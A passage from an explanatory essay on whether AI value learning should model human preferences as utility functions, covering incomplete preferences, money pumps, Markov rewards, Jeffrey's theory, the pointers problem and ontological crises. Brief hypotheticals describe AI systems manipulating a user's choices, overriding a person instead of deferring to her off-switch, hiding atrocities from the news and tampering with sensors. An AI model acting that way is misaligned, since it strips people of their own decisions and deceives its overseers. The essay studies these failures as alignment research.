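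In this setting, 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they said so in only about 3% of comparisons. They weren't just using the phrase to mean "the same". When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants also tended to say they didn't know when the gambles differed a lot, and to call them equal when they were more alike. Leila's careers are an extreme case of this.

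Uncertain beliefs explained few of these gaps. Among participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% still reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37% reported a gap. The gaps therefore most likely came from participants' attitudes to risk, which a utility function is supposed to capture.

The same people also answered every question without the option of saying "the same" or "don't know". They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated with those options, and 95% of them reversed at least one. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people had said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that people have gaps in their preferences that they aren't aware of. The pattern is suggestive, but people would also make mistakes more often on hard questions.

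In a version with hidden payments and amounts written as long sums, 76% of participants said at least once that they didn't know. Some of them may have been stuck on the arithmetic. Neither research team studied anything like Leila's decision, so the experiments show that gaps exist but not how common they are in the choices that interest pluralists most.

### The Allais choices

A person can rank every option in front of her and still fit no utility function. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in 1953 with two choices between large prizes. Imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

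| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| B | nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| C | €1 million | €1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain. The same people often prefer D to C because the chances of winning are almost equal and D's prize is five times as large.

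Set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of €5 million at 1, and write x for the utility of €1 million. Preferring A to B requires

x > 0.10 × 1 + 0.89x,

so x must be greater than 10/11, or about 0.909. Preferring D to C requires

0.10 × 1 > 0.11x,

so x must be less than 0.909. No value of x satisfies both conditions.

The pattern violates Independence, the axiom that mixing the same thing into both options shouldn't change which one a person prefers. A and B are identical on tickets 12–100, and so are C and D. On the other tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

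We can defend the common choices by describing the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing with B means having turned down a certain million, which would be much more painful than losing with D. If we give that outcome a utility of −2 and set x at 0.8, A is worth 0.8 and B 0.792, while D is worth 0.10 and C 0.088, so a utility function fits both choices. But the function now has to account for what the person might have had as well as what she gets. If an observer may always add such details, some function will fit any choices, and the theory no longer rules anything out.

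When Allais put a version of these choices to Savage, Savage gave the same answers as most people, which violate his own axioms. He later laid the gambles out in a table by ticket, decided that his preference for D had been a mistake, and changed it. Other people see the same table and keep their answers. An AI that treated the common answers as an error would have been right about Savage but might be wrong about these people.

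### Does rationality require completeness?

If an ideally rational person would have complete preferences, an AI might treat Leila's indecision as a flaw to correct, like a false belief about smoking. The main argument for completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

Suppose Leila holds the nursing offer with the raise, N+. An agency offers her the orchestra job, M, in exchange. She prefers neither, so nothing in her preferences rules out the exchange, and she accepts. The agency then offers her nursing at the original pay, N, in exchange for M. Again she prefers neither and accepts. She now has N, although she prefers the N+ she started with. The agency can repeat the process by moving her from N to M and then to nursing at £500 less, and each round costs her another £500 a year. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump.

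It works less reliably on Leila than on Armstrong's dessert eater, who keeps swapping in a cycle because he prefers each dessert to the last. Leila's preferences allow the exchanges but don't require them.

According to Tan and colleagues, Johan Gustafsson gave the most extensive version of the argument in 2022. He used a money pump to argue for completeness and then used completeness to argue for the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If the argument for completeness fails, his arguments for the other three axioms lose a premise.

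Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that the pump depends on an assumption about how people may choose when offers come one after another. Leila can make it a rule never to accept an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may still exchange N+ for M, but when the agency then offers N, she refuses because she gave up N+, which is better. She keeps the orchestra job, which she doesn't consider worse than what she started with. Sami Petersen turned the idea into a formal rule the same year and proved that agents with incomplete preferences who follow it are safe from money pumps.

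Thornley asked whether advanced AI systems would satisfy the axioms and took no position on whether rationality requires them. Tan and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require them.

Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle of decision-tree separability, which implies that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what could still happen. Suppose Omar has the same preferences as Leila and also holds the orchestra job, but nobody ever offered him N+. Thornley's rule lets Omar accept N but forbids Leila from doing so. They have the same options from here on, so anyone who accepts the principle will object that the rule lets Leila's past restrict what she may choose now.

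The principle is attractive because it implies that people should ignore sunk costs, but it seems too strong in this case. By accepting N, Leila would complete a series of choices that she ranks below another series that was open to her, and she can reasonably care about that. Omar would not complete such a series by accepting N.

John Wentworth and David Lorell made a different reply in 2023. They argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can miss opportunities even if nobody exploits it. Suppose Leila judges everything by two utility functions, one for helping people and one for music, and prefers a change only if neither function falls and at least one rises. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide which of two changes somebody offers her. Heads would bring +5 for helping and −1 for music, and tails would bring −1 for helping and +5 for music. Taken separately, she ranks neither change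 above staying as she is. If she refuses both, she gains nothing. If she decides today to accept whichever comes, she can expect

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2

on both functions. She therefore prefers the policy of accepting, and someone who follows that policy acts as if she had added the two functions together.

This is a better argument for completeness than the money pump, because it is based on what Leila herself wants. But it requires her to foresee the offers and their odds. It also doesn't determine how she should weigh helping against music in general, since many policies would claim every sure gain, and they correspond to different weights. An AI that picked one set of weights for her would be making a decision that the argument leaves to her.

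Tan and colleagues report that many decision theorists ask only that a person's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that she could fill in the gaps in at least one way without contradicting herself. Leila passes this test because she could rank the orchestra above both nursing offers, below both or between them. The Allais choices fail it because they violate Independence however the gaps are filled. Tan and colleagues also cite a proof by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent could feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms. Even an ideal that we accept in theory may therefore be out of reach for people and machines.

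If rationality doesn't require completeness, an AI that fills in the gaps in Leila's preferences isn't correcting a mistake. Tan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people towards the careers a program rates best, when those people haven't formed that preference themselves. An AI that gave the orchestra 6 points and nursing 5.5 would have a reason to show Leila more concert videos and fewer messages from the hospital.

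### Representing the gaps

One alternative is to give each outcome a list of numbers, or vector. Suppose Leila rates careers by how much they help people, how much music they involve, and annual pay in thousands of pounds. Nursing is (8, 3, 30), nursing with the raise is (8, 3, 30.5), and the orchestra is (4, 8, 30). One career counts as better than another if none of its numbers is lower and at least one is higher. This rule ranks nursing with the raise above nursing without it and leaves both unranked against the orchestra, as Leila does.

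The rule also leaves easy choices unranked. An office job rated (2, 3.1, 30) helps people far less than nursing but involves slightly more music, so the rule doesn't rank the two, even though Leila would choose nursing at once. The problem grows with the number of values. If each of ten values were equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of the others, one option would win on all ten only about once in 500 comparisons.

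Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents that optimise several objectives cannot identify incommensurable options, meaning options that lack a common measure. Asking a human would help, but Wang considers this insufficient in many of the settings where such agents would work. For example, an AI that asked Leila about every unranked pair would also ask her about the one involving the office job.

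A set of utility functions handles the office job better. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to drop completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and represent a person by a set U of functions instead of one:

X ≽ Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U,

where E is the expected value. In other words, the person ranks two options only when all her functions agree. If her beliefs are uncertain too, the functions must also agree for every probability she considers possible.

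Suppose each of Leila's functions gives a weight w to helping people and 1 − w to music, where w can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and adds 0.1 points for every £500 of pay above £30,000. Her scores at the two ends of the range are:

| Career | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Nursing with the raise | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Orchestra | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Office job | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Every function ranks the raise above no raise and nursing above the office job. The functions differ on whether nursing ranks above the orchestra, and the extra £500 doesn't change that.

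A drawback of using a set of utility functions is that someone has to decide where the set ends. It is hard to justify stopping Leila's weights at 0.6 rather than 0.61, and a small shift in the boundary could leave two options unranked where one had been firmly preferred. Learning a whole set also takes more evidence than learning one function. And when the functions rank options differently, the AI still needs a rule for whether to wait, ask or act.

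Giving each function a probability and averaging the scores produces a single utility function again, and therefore a complete ranking. Averaging makes sense if Leila has a preference that the AI hasn't discovered, but if she has none, the AI has made one up.

Tan and colleagues propose modelling how people arrive at their preferences in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. Leila would first judge the two careers separately on each thing she cares about, such as usefulness, beauty and security. She would then try to commensurate these judgements, or weigh them against each other in a way that suits the situation. This might produce a ranking, or it might leave the two careers unranked. Finally, she would act on whatever ranking she had.

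An AI with this model could remember why Leila hesitated. It could also account for her weighing the same values differently in different roles. At work she might readily trade a little beauty for usefulness, and one utility function might describe her well there, even if she refused to trade the two at the same rate throughout her life.

The proposal is still more of an outline than a method. Tan and colleagues say little about how people carry out the second stage, which is the most important. They concede that decisions alone may not reveal enough about a person's evaluative concepts, and suggest that an AI could take approximate meanings of words such as "helpful" from language models. A model with so many parts could also explain almost any decision unless researchers found independent evidence for each part.

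According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang thinks that people facing options on a par either commit or drift. If Leila commits to nursing, she dedicates herself to something about it, such as caring for strangers, and this makes nursing better for her than it was before. If she drifts into nursing, she chooses it without adding this value, and it remains on a par with the orchestra.

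If Chang is right, an AI could predict Leila's commitment perfectly and still not be justified in acting on the prediction before she commits, because the value would come from the commitment itself. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang still welcomes machines' help with decisions such as choosing a school, a career or whether to have children. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her project, funded by a British grant for AI safety, to redesign how AI systems handle such choices.

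One can accept the practical advice without believing that commitments create value. Even then, an AI should ask Leila before treating a gap as closed, because it may predict her answer wrongly.

### What forced comparisons do

Developers who train a reward model usually ask people to pick the better of two responses, even when those people can't rank the two. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that forcing this choice can make a rational person look unreliable.

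In one model, a robot has found a possible improvement on what a person is doing now. It can carry out the plan, drop it, or defer to her, in which case she can approve the plan or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise her utility, which it must learn from her earlier choices. If she always picks what she values more, deferring is never worse than the other options. But if her choices contain random errors and the robot knows her utility function exactly, it does better by deciding for her.

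Now suppose Leila has two utility functions and no settled way to combine them. When someone forces her to choose, she uses whatever weight comes to mind, and it varies from one occasion to the next. If her weight on helping people averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and we ignore pay, she chooses nursing over the orchestra whenever the weight exceeds 0.556, which happens about 29% of the time.

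Benavoli and colleagues derive a general formula for such a person, which holds approximately when the weight doesn't vary much:

P(she picks X over Y) ≈ Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ).

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are X's lead over Y on the two functions, t is the average weight on the first function, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. For nursing against the orchestra, Δ₁ = 4 and Δ₂ = −5, so the formula gives Φ(−0.5/0.9), or a 29% chance that she picks nursing. Her apparent errors come entirely from the conflict between her values. If both functions had put the orchestra ahead by 0.5, its average lead would be the same, but the weight would make no difference and she would pick the orchestra every time.

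A robot that assumes Leila has a single utility function will conclude that she slightly prefers the orchestra and chooses wrongly 29% of the time. If it is certain of that function, it will accept the orchestra job on her behalf without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this problem goes away if Leila can say that two options are incomparable and the robot keeps track of both functions. If she is rational, deferring to her is then never dominated, meaning that neither of the robot's other options beats it on both functions.

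The theorem assumes that people settle conflicts with a randomly varying weight. Someone who always broke ties in favour of the better-paid job would answer consistently, so her answers would not reveal the gap in her preferences. The bad result also requires the robot to be certain of the person's utility function. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility function, a robot that relied on one best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. A developer could therefore get some of the protection by making the robot less certain of its estimate, without modelling incomplete preferences.

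The repair also has a drawback. In the version with two functions, the person keeps her current arrangement unless the robot's plan is better, and a plan that helps on one function but hurts on the other doesn't count as better. The robot would therefore respect Leila's indecision but do little to help her resolve it.

Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment methods flawed from the start because they force comparisons. The damage depends on how often people face options they can't rank. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people rarely had this problem with simple gambles, and concluded that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes in such gambles fairly well.

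### The case for an approximation

The best defence of utility functions is that they represent people's preferences compactly, even though those preferences have gaps. A thousand outcomes form 499,500 pairs. An AI could store Leila's verdict on each pair, including every "don't know", but it could not rank a new outcome from that record alone. A function with a few well-chosen weights would rank it immediately. Tan and colleagues agree that this compactness is part of what makes utility functions so useful, and they want any replacement to keep it.

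There is also evidence that a single utility function is often a good approximation. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 menus of consumer goods and let them choose more than one item from each. Most came close to maximising a utility function, usually one with several ties. A single function may therefore represent almost all of a person's preferences over such goods.

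A person's preferences can look orderly partly because of how researchers ask about them. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews experiments in which people either choose between two options or say what change would make the options equally good. The two methods give systematically different preferences. Researchers who want complete preferences, for instance to keep the mathematics simple, can count only the choices. This gives them a cleaner utility function, but it discards the other answers, which are also evidence about the person's values.

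The approximation is least trustworthy where two scores are close, so an AI could ask the person whenever the gap is small. This would prevent the AI from picking Leila's career because of a half-point difference. But two brands of cereal may also be half a point apart, and she would not want to be asked about those. With a single score for each option, the AI can't distinguish the cereals, which hardly differ, from the careers, which differ enormously in ways that happen to balance. A set of functions would let it do so, because Leila's functions would all give the cereals nearly equal scores but would differ sharply in how they compare the careers. An AI could use one function for the shopping and keep the whole set for decisions like her choice of career.

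## What the function ranges over: states, histories, events or a person's own concepts

Leila's utility functions assigned numbers to careers. An AI that helped her in daily life would also have to score late trains and broken promises, so its designers need to decide what kind of input its utility function takes. The function could score single moments, whole histories, complete physical worlds or propositions such as "Leila becomes a nurse". Some preferences are easy to express in one of these forms but impossible in another.

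### Rewards and promises

A reward function scores each moment separately, and the scores are then added up. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. If he is right, a reward function can represent anything a person wants.

Tan and colleagues give promise-keeping as an example of what such a sum can miss. Suppose that on Monday Maya either promises to help a friend move house on Saturday or says nothing. If she has promised, she would rather help on Saturday than rest. If she has said nothing, she would rather rest. Her preference after a promise requires

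R(promise) + R(help) > R(promise) + R(rest),

so helping must earn more than resting. Her preference after saying nothing requires

R(silence) + R(rest) > R(silence) + R(help),

so resting must earn more than helping. No reward function can do both if its description of Saturday leaves out what happened on Monday.

A utility function over whole histories doesn't have this difficulty. It could assign 5 to promising and helping, −5 to promising and resting, 0 to making no promise and resting, and −1 to making no promise and helping. A reward function can also represent these preferences if the designers add "has an outstanding promise" to the description of each state. But they then have to know in advance which parts of the past matter to Maya, which is part of what the AI was supposed to learn.

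### What a reward can express

A reward that depends only on the present step is called a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task that a designer might use rewards to convey to a learning agent. The designer might specify which policies are acceptable, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The designer might also rank policies, or rank the courses of events that the agent could bring about. The researchers proved that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can capture.

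Suppose a robot lays the table for lunch and dinner, and its owner wants blue plates at one meal and white plates at the other, in either order. The reward at dinner must then be higher for white plates if lunch was blue, and higher for blue plates if lunch was white. A dinner reward that doesn't depend on lunch can't meet both conditions. Abel and colleagues give the similar example of a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

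They also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express. Such sets tended to become more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function or report that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both. A reward function that captures what Maya wants at home might therefore fail at her office, even if another function would work there.

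*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that these results are counterexamples and don't give a general test. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, provide one. They start from preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories. The reward for a new step t after a history h can then simply be the change in utility:

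r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h).

This rescues the reward hypothesis, but only by allowing the reward to depend on everything that has happened so far.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories A and B, and put the same experience t before each of them. The axiom requires that this multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

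u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, discounted by γ, represents them. If a holiday is worth 10 points more than a week at work, and γ is 0.9 for a trip to the dentist, then the dentist followed by the holiday must be worth 9 points more than the dentist followed by work. γ can shrink the difference but can't reverse it. But a promise reverses Maya's preference between helping and resting. If helping is normally worth 1 point less to her than resting, but 10 points more after a promise, γ would have to be −10.

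Combining goals with different time horizons causes another problem. Suppose Leila discounts helping people by a factor of 0.9 a year and music by a factor of 0.5, and gives them equal weight today. Viewed from today, helping people in five years has a weight of 0.59 and music has a weight of 0.03. But if an AI recalculates her priorities in five years without remembering when it started, it will give the two goals equal weight again. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that agents with several objectives probably need rewards that depend on the past, or a state description that contains the same information. It proposes adding one number to the state for each objective.

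Some preferences can't be represented by a function of histories either. Someone may want a guard who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. If nobody does, an honest guard and a corrupt guard would leave identical histories, so no function of histories could rank one above the other. Abel and colleagues give an abstract example in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies matter only through the histories they produce. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that lays the table, but people do care what a friend or an AI would do if tempted.

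### The cost of scoring histories

A utility function over histories can represent more preferences than momentary rewards can, but there are far more histories than states. If one of ten things can happen each day, there are ten possible states for a day and ten million possible histories for a week, which is too many for an AI to learn a separate number for each.

An unrestricted function can also fit any behaviour, the same problem that arose with the Allais choices. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible utility function might fit these purchases by giving apples a higher value than oranges. But a function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to all others fits them equally well, and is useless for predicting what she will buy next.

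One compromise is a reward machine, which *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) discusses as a way to reward behaviour that extends over time. It keeps track of a few facts about the past and changes the rewards accordingly. Maya's reward machine would need only two settings, one for when she has an outstanding promise and one for when she doesn't. Making a promise would switch it to the first setting, where helping earns more reward than resting, and keeping the promise would switch it back.

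Researchers also have practical reasons to keep using rewards. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), much of the history of rewards has more to do with the computations they make possible than with what they can express. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless shows how to do without them by using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, to define optimal behaviour for a general class of utility functions over histories.

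### Complete physical worlds

A history of observations leaves out whatever the observer doesn't notice, such as, in Soares's example, the betrayal of a friend in hiding. To account for such events, the utility function has to depend on what actually happened.

An obvious solution is to apply the function to the whole world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against a version of this idea that he calls reductive utility. Reductive utility makes three assumptions. A possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, such as the position and momentum of every particle. A rational agent's utility function assigns a number to each world. The function is also computable, which means that a program given a description of a world can calculate its utility to any desired precision in finite time.

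His first objection is that a function defined on particles is too far removed from anything people think about. If the input is a list of particles, the function must include a way to identify which of them make up the friend and whether the friend is in danger. It would need similar detectors for beauty and consciousness. People had values long before they knew about particles, and the function would lose its inputs if physicists replaced particles with something else in their theories.

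The second objection concerns computability. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program could read the digits in order and output 10 when it found a 1. But if the agent never pressed the button, the program would keep reading forever. After a million zeros, the utility could still be either 10 or −10, and no finite number of zeros determines it, even roughly. Reductive utility therefore rules out this preference, even though it is easy to understand.

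The objection matters most for preferences about the unlimited future, such as wanting humanity never to die out. Real people may have deadlines, and if the penalty applied after 1,000 days, a program would only need to read 1,000 digits.

### Propositions instead of worlds

Demski recommends a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized. It assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, or events, such as "I go for a swim with friends". Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its desirability. De Font-Reaulx's V has a similar domain, since its outcomes also leave most of the world unspecified.

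Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the theory with the example of a swim. A swimmer might or might not get cramp, so the value of the swim depends on how likely cramp is. If A and B are two propositions that can't both be true, the value of "A or B" is their average, weighted by their probabilities:

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

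Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that Sam swims and gets cramp, which he values at −5, and a 0.3 probability that he swims without cramp, which he values at 5. Going for a swim means that one or the other happens, so its value is

[0.2 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5] / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

The −5 for cramp is itself an average. Sam might get cramp near the shore, with probability 0.16 and value −4, or in deep water, with probability 0.04 and value −9. Under Bolker's axioms, every proposition can be divided further in this way, so none of them describes exactly one complete world. The theory only requires the value of a proposition to equal the probability-weighted average of the values of the more detailed propositions it divides into, so it never needs the utility of a whole universe.

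Every value in the theory therefore depends on beliefs, as the value of Miriam's vaccination did. If Sam learned that cramp was rarer than he thought, and the two probabilities changed to 0.05 and 0.45, the value of swimming would rise from 1 to 4, even though he would dislike cramp as much as before.

Jeffrey's theory also avoids the need to imagine impossible gambles. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern method, Sam might have to imagine that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory uses only the probabilities that Sam already assigns to events, and Jeffrey considered this its main advantage.

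The price is that Sam's preferences say less about the numbers behind them. Say that Sam gives staying out of the water a probability of 0.5 and a value of −1. Provided that nothing he considers possible has a value of −10 or lower, the following two sets of numbers represent exactly the same preferences:

| Event | Probability | Value | Alternative probability | Alternative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
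| Swims and gets cramp | 0.20 | −5 | 0.10 | −10 |
| Swims without cramp | 0.30 | 5 | 0.45 | 3.33 |
| Doesn't swim | 0.50 | −1 | 0.45 | −1.11 |

In the alternative version, Sam thinks cramp is half as likely and minds it twice as much. Swimming then has a value of 0.91 instead of 1, but it keeps its place in his ranking, as does every other combination of these events. Under Jeffrey's theory, an AI that knew only the ranking couldn't tell which version was right. Broome notes that if a person's utilities have no upper or lower limit, the ranking leaves open only the usual choice of zero and unit.

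Also, an act's high value in Jeffrey's theory is not always a reason to do it. In an example Broome discusses, you and your twin each choose whether to be nice or nasty. If you are nice, you get 5 when your twin is nice and 0 when she is nasty. If you are nasty, you get 7 when she is nice and 1 when she is nasty. Suppose you think so alike that you have a 90% chance of making the same choice. Being nice then has a value of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and being nasty has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't influence hers, and you get more by being nasty whatever she does.

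Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory may be flawed as a guide to decisions but works well as an account of how good things are. If you learned that you were going to be nice, you would be right to be pleased, because this would be a sign that your twin would be nice too. An AI could therefore use the theory to represent what Sam values, but it might need a different rule for choosing what to do.

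### What propositions solve

An agent that uses Jeffrey's theory can handle the button without inspecting an endless string of digits. It only needs a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that it never will and a 45% probability that it will press on the first day, halving with each day after that. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a press, the probability that it never will has risen to 47%, and the value of waiting has fallen to about 0.6. After five days, the value is about −5.6. Pressing immediately is worth 10, so the agent does that.

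Demski doesn't claim that this solves every problem of procrastination. If waiting has some benefit, an agent could keep believing, without contradiction, that it will press the button later, and never press it. He also can hardly believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but finds it much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

In a review published with Demski's essay, the reviewer argues that the theory handles the button less well than it seems to. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent will press the button on the day whose number equals the number of steps the program takes to finish. If the program runs forever, the agent never presses the button. A program can calculate the probability of a press on any given day, but no program can calculate the probability that the agent ever presses the button. Switching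 from worlds to propositions doesn't help in this case. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions.

The reviewer agrees with Demski that changing concepts are a real problem, but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey's theory. A complete solution would have to specify the propositions' language and how their desirabilities change as the agent learns. If Sam's propositions are about muscles and an AI's are about molecules, knowing that both follow the averaging rule doesn't help much. The reviewer thinks a different theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, can solve the problem while keeping utility functions, though it has to replace ordinary expected values and has its own drawbacks.

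This criticism seems right. Jeffrey's theory lets an AI represent values in everyday terms, which is an advantage over reductive utility, but it doesn't translate those terms into the AI's own. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theory to people who are still working out what they value, and proves that under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility. This result gives Sam a reason to think further about what he wants, but an AI would still have to connect his concepts to its own.

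### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this connection is the main conceptual obstacle to giving an AI human values. A person senses light and sound, and infers from them that there are trees, cars and other people, some of whom are happy. Most of what people value is inferred in this way, and statisticians call such inferred things latent variables.

People also want these things to be real. Someone whose brother disappeared ten years ago may hope that he is living happily somewhere, although she will never find out. She wants him to be happy, and merely believing that he is would not satisfy her. But his happiness is a concept in her picture of the world, and a more accurate picture might not contain that concept. Wentworth calls this difficulty the pointers problem, because her concepts seem to her to point to things in the world, and an AI has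 to work out what those things are, if there are any.

He gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. What should an AI do for her if there are no ghosts? If it adopts her picture of the world, it can look after the ghosts, but it will make false predictions. Using its own picture will improve its predictions, but that picture contains no ghosts for her preference to refer to.

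The AI could ignore the ghosts and satisfy her other preferences if she only left out a bowl of rice for them now and then. But suppose she is honest and looks after her relatives because she thinks her ancestors' ghosts are watching. If she stopped believing in them, she might not know what to value, and an AI couldn't settle this just by removing the ghosts from her preferences. Correcting the smoker's beliefs about his health was simpler, because he and the AI agreed about what an illness was.

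Asking a person to compare outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. If she ranks a world low whenever she sees mass graves on the news, the AI may learn to keep mass killings out of the news. The AI could describe its planned actions instead, but she may not understand them or be able to predict their effects, just as someone from before modern science would have trouble judging a proposal for genetic engineering.

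### Concepts that different minds share

Many concepts are less troublesome than ghosts. Wentworth points out that even an alien could notice that trees resemble each other, and that studying one tree helps predict what the next is like. The alien would therefore have reason to form a similar concept.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a match is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latent variables, each of which accounts for everything that connects the two. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers, whatever variable Bob uses. She can be sure of this only if her variable meets two conditions:

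- Once she knows its value, neither observation tells her anything more about the other.
- Either observation on its own is enough to determine its value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so Alice can learn it by measuring either part, and once she knows it, the details of one part give her no more information about the other. The bias of a coin can fail the second condition. Ten tosses don't reveal the coin's exact bias, so Bob might predict the next ten tosses just as well without having any variable from which Alice could recover the exact bias.

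Happiness is harder to infer from observations than temperature, since a person can smile while feeling miserable. If Alice observes a smile and a tone of voice, neither may be enough to tell whether someone is happy. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that Bob's variable will match hers, although it still might. As reasons for optimism in practice, Wentworth and Lorell point out that young children learn new words from a handful of examples, and that researchers find many human-recognisable concepts inside artificial neural networks.

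The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations. This is reasonable for thermometer readings, but the assumption fails if a woman expects to hear her grandfather's footsteps at night and an AI doesn't.

### When the old concepts disappear

An AI can face the same problem with its own goals when it learns more about the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things an agent believes the world consists of. Suppose programmers tell an AI that knows only classical physics to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the AI then switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, and its goal may lose its meaning.

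The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the AI's goal in terms of its sensor readings, since the AI can keep the same sensors when its model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because a sensor reading is only a stand-in for what the programmers want, and the AI might tamper with the sensor. He proposes translating the utility function from the old model of the world into the new one.

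His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The method looks for a map from the new cells to the old ones and another map back. To test a pair of maps, it translates a new cell into the old model, uses that model to predict the effect of a step left or right, and translates the answer back. The result should be close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. A program starts with random maps and keeps adjusting them to reduce the total mismatch.

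The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors and divided the middle cell about equally between two old cells. Each new cell then gets the average utility of the old cells that match it. The table shows the translation of the agent's original goal and, as a further illustration, of a goal that gives the four old cells utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
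|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Original goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Further right is better | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

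The corridor is also an easy case because the new model is similar to the old one. The method always returns the best match it can find, even if that match is poor. If an AI used the method to translate a concern for ghosts, it might match "the ghost is content" with whatever explains the same experiences, such as a night without creaking floorboards. It could then repair the floor and count the ghost as content. To avoid this, the AI would have to measure how well the two models match and ask the person what to do when the match is poor.

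## Whether behaviour can show what a person values

Even when an AI and a person describe the world in the same terms, the AI still has to find out what the person values. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer this from what people do, but it can fail in three ways that collecting more of the same data won't fix. Several reward functions may predict exactly the same behaviour. The AI may not know how the person's values lead to actions, or its model of this may be nearly right but wrong in a way that matters.

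### Two explanations of a walk

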